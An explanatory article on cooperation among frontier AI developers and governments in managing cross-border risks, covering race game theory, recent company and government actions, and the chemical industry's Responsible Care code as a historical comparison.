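# Why companies may need to cooperate alongside governments when privately developed technologies carry global risk

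## Private companies, governments and risks that cross borders

Private companies make and run several technologies that could harm people who never dealt with those companies, including people in other countries. Examples include nuclear reactors, gases that thin the ozone layer, made-to-order strands of DNA from dangerous viruses and powerful artificial intelligence (AI) models. In each case, decisions by a company's managers and engineers make an accident or misuse more or less likely. Governments respond with laws, and in some industries companies have also set rules for one another, sometimes years before a law came and sometimes in the hope of preventing one. Such cooperation has a mixed record, and it invites suspicion because competitors who agree on limits may end up serving themselves. It is now a pressing matter in AI, where a handful of rival firms develop the most capable systems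 and lawmakers have only begun to write rules for them.

### The basic terms

An *externality* is a cost or benefit of an action that falls on people who had no part in deciding on it. For example, when someone uses a company's image generator to fake sexual pictures of a real person, the product's price does not reflect the harm to the victim. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a review of the evidence for policymakers, gives this example and adds that companies have less reason to pay for safety when harms are diffuse, delayed or hard to trace.

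A *public good* is something that one person can enjoy without using it up and that is hard to withhold from people who did not contribute to it, such as an intact ozone layer. Public goods tend to produce a *collective action problem*, in which everyone would gain if all cooperated, but each gains more by not cooperating. The philosopher Tim Juvshik gave the example in 2023 of a city that wants a subway. Every resident gains if all pay a small tax or fare, but each does better by keeping the money while the others pay. This is *free-riding*, which means benefiting from others' contributions without making one. Juvshik had in mind an open letter of March 2023, whose signers asked AI laboratories to stop training models stronger than OpenAI's GPT-4 for at least six months. A laboratory that carried on would have been free-riding, because it would have gained a lead over those that stopped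 while sharing in any safety their pause produced.

Safety fits the definition of a public good better than AI itself does. If no developer releases a model that helps people build weapons, everyone is safer, including the developers that spent nothing on precautions. Juvshik calls AI a public good, but that stretches the term because a company can cut off a customer who does not pay.

Companies can cooperate much more easily on some tasks than on others. *Collective Action on Artificial Intelligence* (De Neufville, 2021), a summary of a review he wrote with Seth Baum, separates races from coordination problems. In a race, a company's interest conflicts with the common interest, whereas in a coordination problem, such as choosing a common technical platform, the two mostly coincide. Competitors can often settle on a shared standard without anyone to enforce it, because a company that ignores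 the standard mainly hurts itself.

Rules for companies differ in who writes them and who can punish a breach. A *voluntary commitment* is a public promise that no law requires a company to keep, such as Meta's published policy of not releasing models it rates as high-risk. Under *industry self-regulation*, companies in one industry set rules for themselves, usually through an association, as when a chemical trade association makes its members sign a safety code. Under *co-regulation*, companies write or run the detailed rules and a government can enforce them. For example, an association might draft a testing standard and a regulator might fine firms that ignore it. The European Union's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice of 2025 comes close to this type, since it gives developers detailed guidance on how to meet the broader duties in the EU's AI Act. A *binding rule* is a duty in law or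 treaty whose breach carries a legal penalty. A recent example is California's SB 53, which requires AI developers to be transparent about their safety policies and about serious incidents. Legal force alone does not determine how well a rule works, since a voluntary commitment that outsiders check may change more than a law that nobody enforces.

### Who the frontier AI developers are

A frontier AI developer is a company that trains AI models at or near the highest level of capability reached so far. On 3 December 2026, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 had the top score among publicly available models on an index by the testing firm Artificial Analysis (Raschka, 2026, *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*). Anthropic's main rivals are OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, and Google. Counts of the leading developers vary with the measure used. The newsletter Interconnects counts four substantive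 providers of closed models, which customers can use only through the developer's own service. Of the 47 developers working on language models in April 2026, the OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, counts eight that offer the best performance available at some price, compared with two developers three years earlier. Entry is expensive. Epoch AI's *Leading AI companies* puts Anthropic's spending on computing at nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026 alone. Other developers are still close behind the leaders. Elon Musk's xAI and Mark Zuckerberg's Meta had regained ground by August, though Axios' *Musk and Zuck make AI comebacks* (2026) still placed the frontier laboratories ahead. Among open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone may download and run, the Chinese Kimi K3.1 Pro matched a score that an Anthropic model had reached 93 days before, and the best American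 one, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind.

These gaps may understate the leaders' advantage because, as Raschka notes, laboratories may have reached the same scores earlier with models they kept private. The gap also varies by skill. On Epoch AI's measure of cyber capabilities, the best open-weight model trails by six to seven months. But Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, described similar gaps in a November 2026 essay, writing that only a few months usually separate the American frontier companies from one another, and that their lead over Chinese models seldom exceeds six to twelve months (quoted in StanislavKrym (2026), *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*). Four or eight companies are few enough to negotiate together, but within a year other developers may offer whatever those companies agree to give up.

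### What companies control

Chesterman (2026) argues in *Architecture Without an Architect?* that private firms make many of the most consequential decisions about frontier AI, including what to build, how quickly, with what safeguards, and when to release it. Part of their control comes from information that outsiders lack. Developers know what data went into a model, what safety problems came up during development, and how it did on internal tests. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes that they keep much of this to themselves, in part for legitimate reasons such as security and trade secrets. They also have internal systems more capable than anything the public can use. Outside scientists cannot simply repeat the work, because training a leading model costs hundreds of millions of dollars.

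Companies also make the daily operating decisions. In the same November essay, Amodei announced that Anthropic had delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, mainly to improve the security of the model's weights and its alignment, meaning how reliably it behaves as intended. Pretraining is the long first stage in which a model learns from a vast body of data. Johnson (2026), in *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security*, quotes Amodei as saying that Anthropic had also paused the general release of new frontier models until its filters against misuse improved, and had limited its employees' use of one model during testing. Anthropic made these decisions itself, and few people outside the company could have known in time that there were decisions to make.

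A company that sells one model in a hundred countries can change a safeguard in all of them on the same day. Companies can also relocate, and Chesterman points out that they tend to seek out permissive jurisdictions, a practice known as regulatory arbitrage. *AI Workers, Geopolitics, and Algorithmic Collective Action* (2025) goes further, drawing on the work of the political economist Susan Strange to claim that transnational corporations wield power in the international system much as states do.

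Companies decide by default when to release their models, but a determined government can take over some of those decisions when the developer is on its territory. In June 2026, Anthropic took two new models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, offline within days of unveiling them, to comply with a directive from President Trump that barred foreign nationals from using them. Two weeks later, at the administration's request, OpenAI limited its new model GPT-5.6 Sol to roughly twenty customers that the administration had approved, according to AsiaOne's *OpenAI and Anthropic limit new AI models to Trump-approved customers* (2026). The US government has also used export controls to limit other countries' access to the advanced chips needed to train frontier models.

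### Three gaps in control by states alone

Even states with such power need companies' cooperation, partly because companies have information that governments lack. A regulator who wants to know what a new model can do usually has to ask its maker. American officials grew worried about AI-assisted hacking in 2026 after Anthropic warned that its Mythos model was good at finding software flaws that criminals could exploit. David Sacks, who co-leads Trump's council of science and technology advisers, complained that Amodei had come to Washington and frightened everyone, but granted that there was some truth in the warning. Officials who depend on developers for warnings have trouble judging whether those warnings are exaggerated, and some developers may not warn them at all. Officials may also act on poor evidence. After the directive against Fable, which Anthropic had pitched as a safer version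 of Mythos, the security expert Alex Stamos said that almost nobody in the cybersecurity industry saw a factual basis for the directive. Laws that compel disclosure can give officials more information, but their drafters need to know what to ask for, and in a young field the developers are often the first to learn which questions matter.

Legislation is also slow. The European Commission proposed the AI Act in 2021. ChatGPT appeared in late 2022, during negotiations over the text, and lawmakers hurried to add generative AI to a law designed around other uses. Chesterman recounts that formal adoption came three years after the proposal. A finished law can also become outdated quickly. Some rules apply to models trained with more than a certain amount of computation, but developers have since found ways to make a model more capable by letting it compute for longer when it answers. A threshold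 based on training doesn't account for that added computation.

The June restrictions did come within days, but through a directive to one company and a request to another, without any new law. Representative Lori Trahan, a Democrat who has co-written a bill on AI, protested that appointees were choosing company by company who got access, with "No law. No process. No oversight." The hearings, drafts and votes that were skipped take time because they let affected people object and make officials give reasons. A state will find it hard to be both fast and deliberate about a technology that changes from month to month.

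The remaining gap is jurisdiction, because a state's authority largely stops at its border. When the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro became public on 4 November 2026, people anywhere could copy them. The United States or the EU can forbid their own companies to use such a model, but neither can send inspectors to its developer in China or recall the copies. Borders also make it harder for victims of cross-border harm to get compensation. *Unbounded Harms, Bounded Law* (2026) lists the obstacles: doubt about which country's law applies, different standards for damages, and courts of very unequal capacity.

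Treaties could in principle close the gap. However, Chesterman reports a 2024 United Nations estimate that only seven states had joined all seven of the most important international AI initiatives, while a hundred or more had joined none. In the Global Digital Compact of the same year, governments made their own commitments on digital technology but only "called on" companies to respect human rights. International rules also have drawbacks, including less freedom for each country to experiment and long negotiations between governments that want different things.

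Jurisdiction may nonetheless be a smaller obstacle for frontier AI than for climate change, to which Juvshik compares it. Every country emits greenhouse gases, but the overwhelming majority of leading AI models come from the United States or China, according to the OECD. Those two governments could therefore regulate most of today's leading developers between them. They would have to agree to do so, and each has reason to fear that the other would free-ride.

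### What companies cannot do

Cooperation among companies has its own gaps, which are harder to close. An association can charge its members dues, but it cannot make firms that stay out pay for a public testing laboratory or a fund for victims. It also cannot make them follow its rules. Anthropic's six-week delay bound only Anthropic. Amodei hoped the example would spread, but he also suggested legislation that would let a federal body, the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, decide when a pause in training is warranted. An association can expel a member or publish its failings, but it cannot search an office, close a laboratory or bring criminal charges, all of which may be necessary against a company that does not care about its reputation.

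Frontier developers also lack a democratic mandate to decide how much risk the public should bear, and their investors expect a return. National laws only partly solve this problem when a risk crosses borders, because foreign citizens have no vote in Washington or Beijing, but they do give some of the people affected a way to remove those who decide.

Self-interest can push companies towards joint rules. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025) compares a possible AI disaster to the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant, because one developer's failure could make the public distrust all of them. Common precautions might therefore protect profits as well as people. The paper also gives two reasons why self-interest may not be enough. A purely self-interested firm will free-ride on the others' precautions. An idealistic founder who is certain of having solved the safety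 problem may ignore every warning and release a dangerous system in good faith, and appeals to the industry's reputation will not persuade such a person.

*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) surveyed 272 experts, who gave primary responsibility for AI risks to developers and to governance actors, a group that includes regulators. The study also describes how company rules and public regulation can fail together. Competition puts cautious developers at a disadvantage and tempts them to lobby for weaker laws, or to offer self-regulation instead, which may not hold. On this view, company rules cannot be relied on to make up for weak laws, because the same competitive pressure undermines both. The survey records judgements rather than outcomes, so it cannot show how often this happens. The history of older industries is better evidence.

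De Neufville concludes that neither government regulation nor markets nor self-organisation solves every collective action problem. This is surely right, but it leaves open which tasks need companies to act together, which need law, and which need both. Engineers at rival firms may be the only people able to warn one another of a newly found flaw before an attacker uses it. Stopping a developer that refuses to stop requires public authority. Either companies or governments could check whether a company keeps its promises, depending largely on whether rivals that gain by racing have any reason to let themselves be checked.

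## The incentive to race and the conditions under which rivals cooperate

Companies that gain by racing can still have reasons to hold back and to let someone check that they are doing so. A small game with made-up numbers shows what those reasons depend on.

Suppose two companies, A and B, develop the same technology. In each round, which might last a year, each company either takes care, spending time and money on tests and safeguards, or races, spending them on speed. Neither sees the other's choice before making its own. The table gives their profits in arbitrary units, with A's first.

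| | B takes care | B races |
|---|---|---|
| **A takes care** | 6, 6 | 1, 9 |
| **A races** | 9, 1 | 3, 3 |

If company B takes care, company A earns 9 by racing and 6 by taking care. If B races, A earns 3 by racing and 1 by taking care. A therefore does better by racing whatever B does, and B is in the same position. Both race and earn 3 each, though they could have earned 6 each by taking care. Game theorists call this kind of collective action problem a *prisoner's dilemma*. It can arise even if neither company is reckless. Promising beforehand to take care does not help, because a company that believes its rival's promise earns 3 more by breaking its own.

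### Repeated rounds, large prizes and hidden cheating

Competitors usually meet more than once, so a company can decide whether to take care next year based on what its rival does this year. The simplest such strategy, the *grim trigger*, is to take care until the rival races, then race forever. Let T be the profit from racing alone (9), R the profit when both take care (6) and P the profit when both race (3). Let d, between 0 and 1, be the weight a company gives to a profit in the next round compared with the same profit now.

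A company that always takes care against a careful rival earns R + dR + d²R and so on, which adds up to R/(1 − d). If it races now, it earns T once and P in every later round, or T + dP/(1 − d) in all. Care pays at least as well when R/(1 − d) ≥ T + dP/(1 − d), which simplifies to

d ≥ (T − R)/(T − P).

With the numbers in the table, the threshold is (9 − 6)/(9 − 3) = 0.5. Two companies that value next year's profit at least half as much as this year's can therefore keep each other careful without a law. They may still both race, because racing remains the best response to a rival that races.

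A larger prize makes care harder to sustain. If racing alone brings 30 instead of 9, the threshold rises to 24/27, or about 0.89. Together, the companies now earn 12 when both take care but 31 when only one races, so they would do best to let one race and split the proceeds. Their agreement might well share the prize without improving safety.

Short horizons have a similar effect, because d reflects both a company's patience and the chance of another round. A patient company might value next year's profit at 0.95 of this year's, but if it sees only an even chance that the contest will still be open by then, its d is about 0.48, just below the threshold. If both companies know which round is the last, neither has a reason to take care in any round. Both will race in the last round because they have no future cooperation to lose. The threat of racing in the last round therefore can't deter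 racing in the round before it, and the same reasoning applies back to the first. Companies that expect one decisive breakthrough soon are close to this case.

So far the careful company has noticed a breach after one round. If cheating stays hidden for k rounds, the cheater collects T in each of them before the punishment starts, and the condition becomes d^k ≥ (T − R)/(T − P). With k = 3 and the original prize, d must be at least 0.79 instead of 0.5. A company whose d is 0.85 will take care if a breach comes to light within four rounds, but not if it takes five. With the prize of 30 and three hidden rounds, the threshold is 0.96. Verification matters because it lowers k, even between companies that dislike each other. Each company also has a selfish reason to accept inspection if the inspectors also visit its rival.

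The game leaves out several obstacles to cooperation. With ten companies, the threat to race after any breach is less believable, because a company that carried it out would also punish the eight others that had kept their word. If a developer outside the arrangement takes enough business to cut the careful companies' profits from 6 to 4, the threshold rises from 0.5 to 0.83. Real companies also misread one another, and under a grim trigger a single false alarm ends cooperation for good. A more forgiving strategy avoids this but deters cheating less.

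The table's largest omission is the effect on everyone outside the companies, since it counts only the companies' profits. It would look the same if "taking care" meant "keeping prices high", in which case the public would want cooperation to break down.

### What normally keeps products safe

Many industries, such as pharmaceuticals, reward companies for reaching the market quickly without a collapse in safety. In *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (2019), Askell, Brundage and Hadfield, all then at OpenAI, asked why AI might differ. They start with three pressures on an ordinary manufacturer. Buyers pay less for products they know to be unsafe, courts make the company pay for injuries, and regulators fine it or ban the product. Together, these pressures limit how far competitors can lower safety.

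Market pressure, regulation and liability each work only if somebody can judge the product and the company that causes harm bears the consequences. Buyers cannot inspect a neural network any more than passengers can inspect aviation software, and waiting to see which systems fail is a poor method when a failure may be irreversible. Developers may not know how risky a system is, and regulators know even less. Much of the harm also falls on people who neither made nor bought the product. A court that buys a biased tool for predicting reoffending suffers less from the bias than the defendants do. A very large disaster could cost more than any company or insurer can pay, which weakens the threat of a lawsuit in the worst cases.

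Askell and colleagues also worry, more speculatively, that a single system could put its developer the equivalent of many years ahead, and that the developer might then reap the rewards before customers or courts had time to react. When they wrote, hardly any laws dealt specifically with AI. The EU and California have since passed some, but those laws have not made it easier for customers to judge a model's dangers.

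### Five factors and four strategies

The same paper works out what would make care worthwhile for a company that is unsure about its rival. Let p be the probability that the rival takes care. A company should take care when its expected profit from doing so, averaged over what the rival might do, exceeds its expected profit from racing. Five quantities enter this comparison, and Askell and colleagues name a favourable condition for each:

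- *high trust*, a high p;
- *shared upside*, a high payoff when both take care;
- *low exposure*, a small loss for a company that takes care while its rival races;
- *low advantage*, a small gain for a company that races while its rival takes care;
- *shared downside*, a low payoff when both race.

With the earlier payoffs, a company that expects its rival to take care with probability p can expect 6p + 1(1 − p), or 1 + 5p, from care and 9p + 3(1 − p), or 3 + 6p, from racing. Racing brings more for every value of p, so in a single round no amount of trust makes care the better choice unless the payoffs change. Suppose customers and regulators take 4 units from a company that races when its rival has shown that care was possible. Racing alone then brings 5, and care becomes the better choice once p is above two-thirds. A further one-unit change in favor of care, in any of the four payoffs,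 lowers that threshold to one half.

Askell and colleagues propose four strategies. The first is to correct false beliefs, such as that safety problems will take care of themselves or that rivals' goals differ more than they really do. The second is joint research, within the limits of antitrust law, on problems such as testing methods and defences against misuse. The third is to open more of AI development to outside scrutiny, for instance by explaining release decisions, admitting visitors to laboratories or paying people to find flaws. They suggest doing this step by step, so that neither side risks much at any one stage. The fourth is to reward high standards and punish low ones through public praise and blame, money, law or early access to new computing hardware.

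Correcting companies' beliefs helps only where those beliefs are wrong. If the payoff from racing really is 9, better information will confirm it. Scrutiny and incentives are more promising because they change what a company earns. Companies can provide some of both by regulating themselves as an industry, which they have sometimes done to forestall a law.

The paper acknowledges its limits. It treats care as a yes-or-no choice that companies make deliberately and can observe in each other, whereas real companies invest in safety to varying degrees and sometimes neglect it by mistake. It also assumes that whoever moves first gains at least a moderate advantage. The research it cites on other industries often finds the opposite, since latecomers can copy the pioneer's work and learn from its errors. If this is true of AI, the temptation to race is smaller than people in the debate usually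 assume.

### Racing to the Precipice

The best-known formal model of an AI race has no repeated rounds. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) describes n teams competing to build the first powerful AI. Each team receives a random capability between 0 and μ, then chooses a safety level between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (full precautions). The team with the highest capability minus safety level wins. The winner's AI works with a probability equal to its team's safety level, and otherwise causes a disaster.

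A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0 and a rival's success at 1 − e, where e is the level of enmity. At e = 0 a team does not mind who wins, and at e = 1 it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster. When μ is large, skill mostly decides the race, because dropping all precautions adds only one point to a team's score. The solution is a *Nash equilibrium*, a set of choices in which no team can gain by changing only its own.

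When teams know nobody's capability, including their own, the probability of disaster is 1 − μ/(en), or zero if μ is at least en. More teams and more enmity both raise the danger. The paper has further formulas for teams that know only their own capability and for teams that know everyone's. Setting μ to 2 and e to 1 gives these probabilities of disaster:

| What each team knows | Two teams | Five teams |
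|---|---|---|
| No capabilities | 0% | 60% |
| Its own capability | 33% | 67% |
| Every team's capability | 42% | 67% |

Armstrong and colleagues were surprised to find that a race becomes more dangerous when teams know where they stand. A team without this information cannot tell whether cutting corners would decide the race. A leader that sees a rival close behind knows that it would, so it reduces its precautions until the rival no longer finds it worthwhile to cut further.

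Both results have exceptions. When teams know only their own capability and skill matters a lot, extra teams can make the race safer, because only weak teams take risks and a weak team is less likely to win against many rivals. With μ at 6 and e at 0.5, for example, the formulas give a 2% chance of disaster for two teams and 0.5% for five. When enmity and μ are both low, the race can be safer if teams know everyone's capability than if they know only their own.

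The result depends largely on the model's assumptions. Each unit of safety reduces speed by a full unit, which excludes precautions that also make a product better. Only the winner's precautions affect the risk. Most importantly, the race happens only once, so a team that learns something about a rival can use the knowledge only to decide how far to cut its own precautions, and cannot reward restraint or respond to a breach.

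In a repeated contest, the same information can make cooperation possible. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two companies that can change speed at any time while safety research advances at a steady rate g. A disaster can happen only when the leading company's capability is ahead of safety, and a disaster ends both companies' profits. Progress raises a company's own profits at rate α and lowers its rival's at rate β.

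Their main result depends on how dangerous racing is, measured as a rate of disaster per unit of time. If the rate is below (1 − g)(α − β), the companies cannot keep to a safe pace for good. If it is above (1 − g)α, pacing remains an equilibrium but unconditional racing does not. Between these limits, both are possible, and which one occurs depends on the companies' expectations. In one of their numerical examples, α is 2, β is 1 and g is 0.5, so the limits are 0.5 and 1. The example's disaster rate of 0.9 falls between them, so either outcome can sustain itself. Faster safety research lowers both limits, which favours pacing.

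In the middle range, a threat like the grim trigger can sustain restraint, but only if each company learns of the other's progress soon enough. While a company keeps its new models internal, it can build a lead that its rival cannot later undo. This is the continuous version of the k hidden rounds above. Fudenberg and Koh therefore think outside observers, such as embedded evaluators, can benefit the companies themselves. Regular disclosure of progress looks wise if companies can respond to it over several years, but Armstrong and colleagues' warning applies if they believe the race is about to end.

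### Whether a greater danger stops the race

Self-interest may not stop a race, even when a disaster would ruin the company that caused it along with everyone else. At the World Economic Forum in January 2026, Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, said he thought he would favour a pause if every competitor joined it. Amodei agreed but doubted that anyone could enforce one. *Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) reports this exchange and takes it as its starting point.

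*The AI Race Is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, argues that a pause could hold. Let W be the value of winning, D the loss from a disaster and q the probability that a finished superintelligence causes one. If nobody builds superintelligence, everyone gets 0. A company that builds it alone has an expected payoff of (1 − q)W − qD. This is negative when q exceeds W/(W + D), so a company then prefers to stop if its rival stops. If its rival builds, it still prefers to build, since it faces the danger either way. Game theorists call this a *stag hunt*, after hunters who can catch a stag only by working together. Players in a stag hunt don't need penalties to cooperate once they are assured that the others will.

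Even an unlikely disaster can outweigh the benefit of winning. If it would be 9 times as bad as winning is good, a probability above 10% is enough, and if it would be 99 times as bad, a probability above 1% is enough. But *The AI Race Is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma* relies on what each decision-maker believes and wants. One reader objected that someone who hopes superintelligence will end ageing may put a very high value on winning. If even one company's leaders think the danger is small, that company remains in a prisoner's dilemma, and if the others expect it to build, they will build too. Evidence about the danger may do more than inspections to solve this problem of the confident founder.

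*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) draws a bleaker conclusion from similar premises. A catastrophe harms every player equally no matter who causes it, so it cancels out when a player compares moving first with being beaten, leaving only the fear of losing. This reasoning holds for a company that is sure its rival will go ahead, but not if the company's own restraint would lead the rival to stop. The two papers by Fudenberg and Koh are mostly about when restraint has this effect.

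*Racing to Ruin* models two companies that can each stop racing permanently, but learn only after a random delay that the other has stopped. If news travels slowly enough, racing until disaster becomes self-enforcing, because a company that stops cannot count on its rival to follow in time. The outcome also depends on trust. If each company strongly suspects that the other is a type that never stops, every equilibrium ends in disaster. If the suspicion is moderate, the companies may stop at once or never. In this moderate range, faster news can do harm by tempting each company to wait for the other to stop first, although very fast news removes this problem.

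Experiments help only a little in choosing among these theories. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, Fernández Domingos and Han (2026) had 338 participants race in pairs. In each round, players chose either safe development, which moved them forward one step, or unsafe development, which moved them one and a half steps and paid more immediately. Each unsafe choice also raised the player's own risk of a setback at the end, up to a maximum of 10%, 60% or 90%. The researchers had predicted that people would play more safely when the maximum was higher, but found no difference between 60% and 90%. Participants' attitudes to risk did not predict their choices either.

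In later exploratory analyses, players were more likely to choose unsafe development if their opponent had just done so. The evidence is weaker for the effect in the paper's title, that players who fall behind take more risks, because it was statistically significant in only one of the two fullest models. Only the player who chose unsafe development bore the risk, so the results provide little evidence about dangers that everyone shares. They are consistent with the view that people in a race pay more attention to their rival than to the hazard.

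### How far one company's restraint goes

*The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) presents an economic model in which companies divide scarce resources between speed and safety as they develop artificial general intelligence (AGI), a system that matches or exceeds people across a wide range of tasks. In the model, the industry puts more of its resources into speed as the number of companies grows. Beyond a critical number, companies keep racing even though they expect AGI to do them more harm than good. Dziuda explains in the University of Chicago's *Competition may push AI firms to favor speed over safety* that a catastrophe would hit a company whether or not it took part, so "they may as well participate and hope to be the one that wins".

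In the same model, when one company convincingly commits to going slowly, its rivals slow down too, and all of them can gain. Companies therefore have a selfish reason to ask for common rules, and a chief executive who calls for regulation while building ever larger AI models is not necessarily a hypocrite.

Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, is less hopeful about unilateral restraint. The paper models three laboratories that divide their computing power among capability research, safety and serving customers. A catastrophe at any of them destroys the future profits of all three. Each laboratory takes into account only a third of the danger that its own speed adds, but keeps the whole benefit of arriving early, including a better chance at the commercial prize.

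Gan calculates how much safer one more month of delay must make the world before a laboratory accepts it. A shared rule that maximises the laboratories' joint profit requires a cut in accumulated hazard equal to r, the monthly discount rate, which he sets at 0.25%. A racing laboratory requires a cut of Nr + κ(N − 1)π, where N is the number of laboratories, κ measures how much a head start improves the odds of winning, and π is the prize's share of the industry's value. With his numbers this is about 8.3%, or 33 times as much, and the prize accounts for nearly all of the difference.

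On these assumptions, racing laboratories take 18 months to go from AI that automates machine-learning engineering to AI that surpasses human scientists in every field, with a 75% chance of catastrophe. A common rule would lengthen this to 69 months and lower the chance to 6%. If only one laboratory cut its capability research to the level set by the common rule, the other two would reduce theirs only from 50% of their computing power to 35%. The chance of catastrophe would fall to 57%, a reduction 27% as large as the one under the common rule.

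Gan took the 75% input from a published scenario and presents the calibration as an illustration. When he starts from 25% instead, racing is still much faster than the common rule, but the prize explains less of the gap. Whether rivals slow down or speed up in response to a little restraint also depends on the numbers. They speed up when the prize is small relative to what every survivor keeps. So in both models the companies would gain from moving together, but the models differ on how much one company's example can influence its rivals.

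Gan also finds that if every laboratory published its capability findings at once, none could get ahead, and all would slow to the coordinated pace. He notes, however, that real publications are late and incomplete, and that they also reach foreign rivals.

### Competing on safety

All these models treat safety as a burden that a company bears for the sake of others. Amodei (2026) argues in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that it can also win business. He uses the phrase "Race to the Top" for inducing other companies to adopt responsible practices through example and market-like pressure. Other companies can copy a safety method once someone has published it. Skilled people prefer to work for a responsible employer, and customers and journalists sometimes favor responsible companies too. Amodei describes asking new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which of Anthropic's practices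 had persuaded them to join. He writes that after a few such conversations, those companies almost always became much more interested in the practice.

This mechanism needs no agreement between competitors, which makes the argument stronger than it may look. In the game at the start of this section, suppose that staff and customers leave a company that races alone and join its careful rival, taking x units of profit with them. Racing alone then earns 9 − x, and being careful alone earns 1 + x. If x is greater than 3, being careful earns more whatever the rival does, even in a single round. The mechanism would require no inspectors and raise no antitrust objections. Profit could plausibly shift this way through recruitment, because AI companies compete hard for a small number of researchers, who can judge a laboratory's practices better than most customers can.

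The evidence that x is large enough is thin. It is mainly Amodei's own account, and he has an obvious interest in the conclusion. *Don't Rely on a Race to the Top*, another LessWrong essay, accepts that customers punish unreliable models and that this pushes developers to fix them, but notes that Meta published a safety framework 17 months after Anthropic did, which is a long time in this industry. Competition for customers also works best on faults that customers notice, and a weak safeguard against designing biological weapons may never inconvenience them. Competitive pressure sets no minimum standard either, so a company that can do without the most scrupulous recruits can ignore it.

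A further objection is that a company has to be near the front for others to copy it, and that getting there speeds up the field. Amodei concedes that the race to the top works better for the leading company, though it works to some extent for others, and that "being ahead also accelerates the field". His defence is that Anthropic has repeatedly given up revenue or part of its lead for its mission. TIME's *Inside Anthropic* reports a second defence, that identifying the dangers requires building and studying powerful systems.

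Gan's model offers a rough test of whether a new laboratory's example on safety can offset the risk added by its entry, though he did not design the model for this purpose. With two racing laboratories, the chance of catastrophe is 53%. A third raises it to 75%, because each laboratory then races harder. If the third laboratory's example persuades all three to raise the share of computing power they devote to safety from 5% to 25%, the chance falls only to about 54%, roughly where it was with two laboratories, because they use some of the added safety to go faster.

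The calculation favors Anthropic more if a less careful company would have taken its place, and less if its success drew in more competitors. The first is quite likely in a field with so much money and talent, but nobody can observe what would have happened. The argument for a race to the top is therefore strongest for a company that joins a race already under way and improves everyone's methods without adding much speed, and weakest for one that sets the pace. Anthropic now leads among public models, so the argument is weaker for it than when the company was small. Amodei does not rely on example alone, and his essay defending the race to the top also proposes a law that would require outside audits and limit the speed of development.

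## The chemical industry's safety code without penalties

In 1989, American chemical companies adopted Responsible Care, a shared code of conduct for running safer and cleaner plants. In practice, members that failed to follow it faced no penalty. American plants must report toxic emissions and serious accidents to the government, so researchers could later compare members with companies that had not joined. Few industries offer such a good test of whether a common interest in safety is enough to make companies careful.

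### Why one accident hurt every company

On 3 December 1984, toxic gas leaked from a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, and killed between 3,000 and 10,000 people. The accident also hurt chemical companies that had no part in it. Some insurers became reluctant to cover any business connected with chemicals, even a harmless one. *Good Fences Make Good Neighbors* (Barnett and King, 2008) quotes a Dow Chemical vice president who concluded that an excellent safety record would not protect a company, because "if another company had an accident, all of us would be hurt".

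Share prices support this view. Barnett and King studied how 92 accidents that injured or killed someone between 1980 and 2000 affected the share prices of 735 companies with chemical operations. On average, the company responsible lost about 1% of its expected market value within five days. Accidents hurt other chemical companies' share prices more after Bhopal than before.

Public opinion was also turning against the industry. The share of Americans who viewed it favourably fell from 30% to 14% between 1980 and 1990, according to polls cited in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (King and Lenox, 2000). Only people living within a few miles of a plant distinguished one company from another. The companies therefore shared a reputation, which gave them a collective action problem.

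Large companies had the strongest reasons to act. In *Policing Pollution*, a study of the code in Australia and North America, Gunningham (1994) notes that these companies depended on their public image and could plan ten years ahead. Many smaller firms ran older, dirtier plants on thin margins and were little known to the public. The large companies needed a way to improve plants they did not own.

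### What members had to do

The Canadian chemical association wrote the first version of Responsible Care in the mid-1980s. Its American counterpart, now called the American Chemistry Council, followed in October 1989 and made the code a condition of membership. The American version had ten guiding principles and six detailed codes, which covered pollution, the safety of chemical processes, workers' health, transport, the later use of products, and emergency planning with a plant's neighbours. Together they listed more than 100 management practices.

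The codes prescribed procedures and left the results to each company. For example, members had to pursue an "ongoing reduction" of waste and emissions, but the codes set no amount. King and Lenox point out that a company could meet this requirement by redesigning its production process or by using less paper in its offices.

Each company graded its own progress once a year on a form signed by its chief executive. No outsider had to check the answers. Gunningham found that in Australia the association followed up with companies that did not return the form but did not try to confirm what the others had written.

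The association could expel a member that persistently ignored the code. Gunningham found no documented expulsion in North America, and six years later King and Lenox still found none in the United States. One board member described the approach to companies that made slow progress as a "velvet glove, but no iron fist". These companies received a call and an offer of help.

Stronger penalties would have been difficult to introduce. Lenox (2003), in *The Prospects for Industry Self-Regulation of Environmental Externalities*, explains that fines among competitors can raise antitrust concerns and that a member facing punishment can leave. Trade associations also depend on their members' support, and many mainly lobby on their behalf. The American association relied on embarrassment instead, and held regular meetings where executives from leading companies could press the laggards to improve.

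Gunningham doubted that this would work even if most companies were willing to pay their share. A willing company still wants to know that its competitors are paying, as in the stag hunt described earlier, and it learns little from the forms they fill in about themselves. An Australian association of mostly smaller manufacturers withdrew from the scheme because it objected to the cost and to a planned rule that might have forced its members to reveal commercial secrets.

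### Who joined and how fast they improved

King and Lenox took their data from the Toxics Release Inventory, a public register of American factories' emissions. They followed 3,606 chemical plants belonging to about 1,500 companies from 1987 to 1996. Only 130 of the companies were members in 1990, and 160 in 1996, but they were large and owned about a third of the plants.

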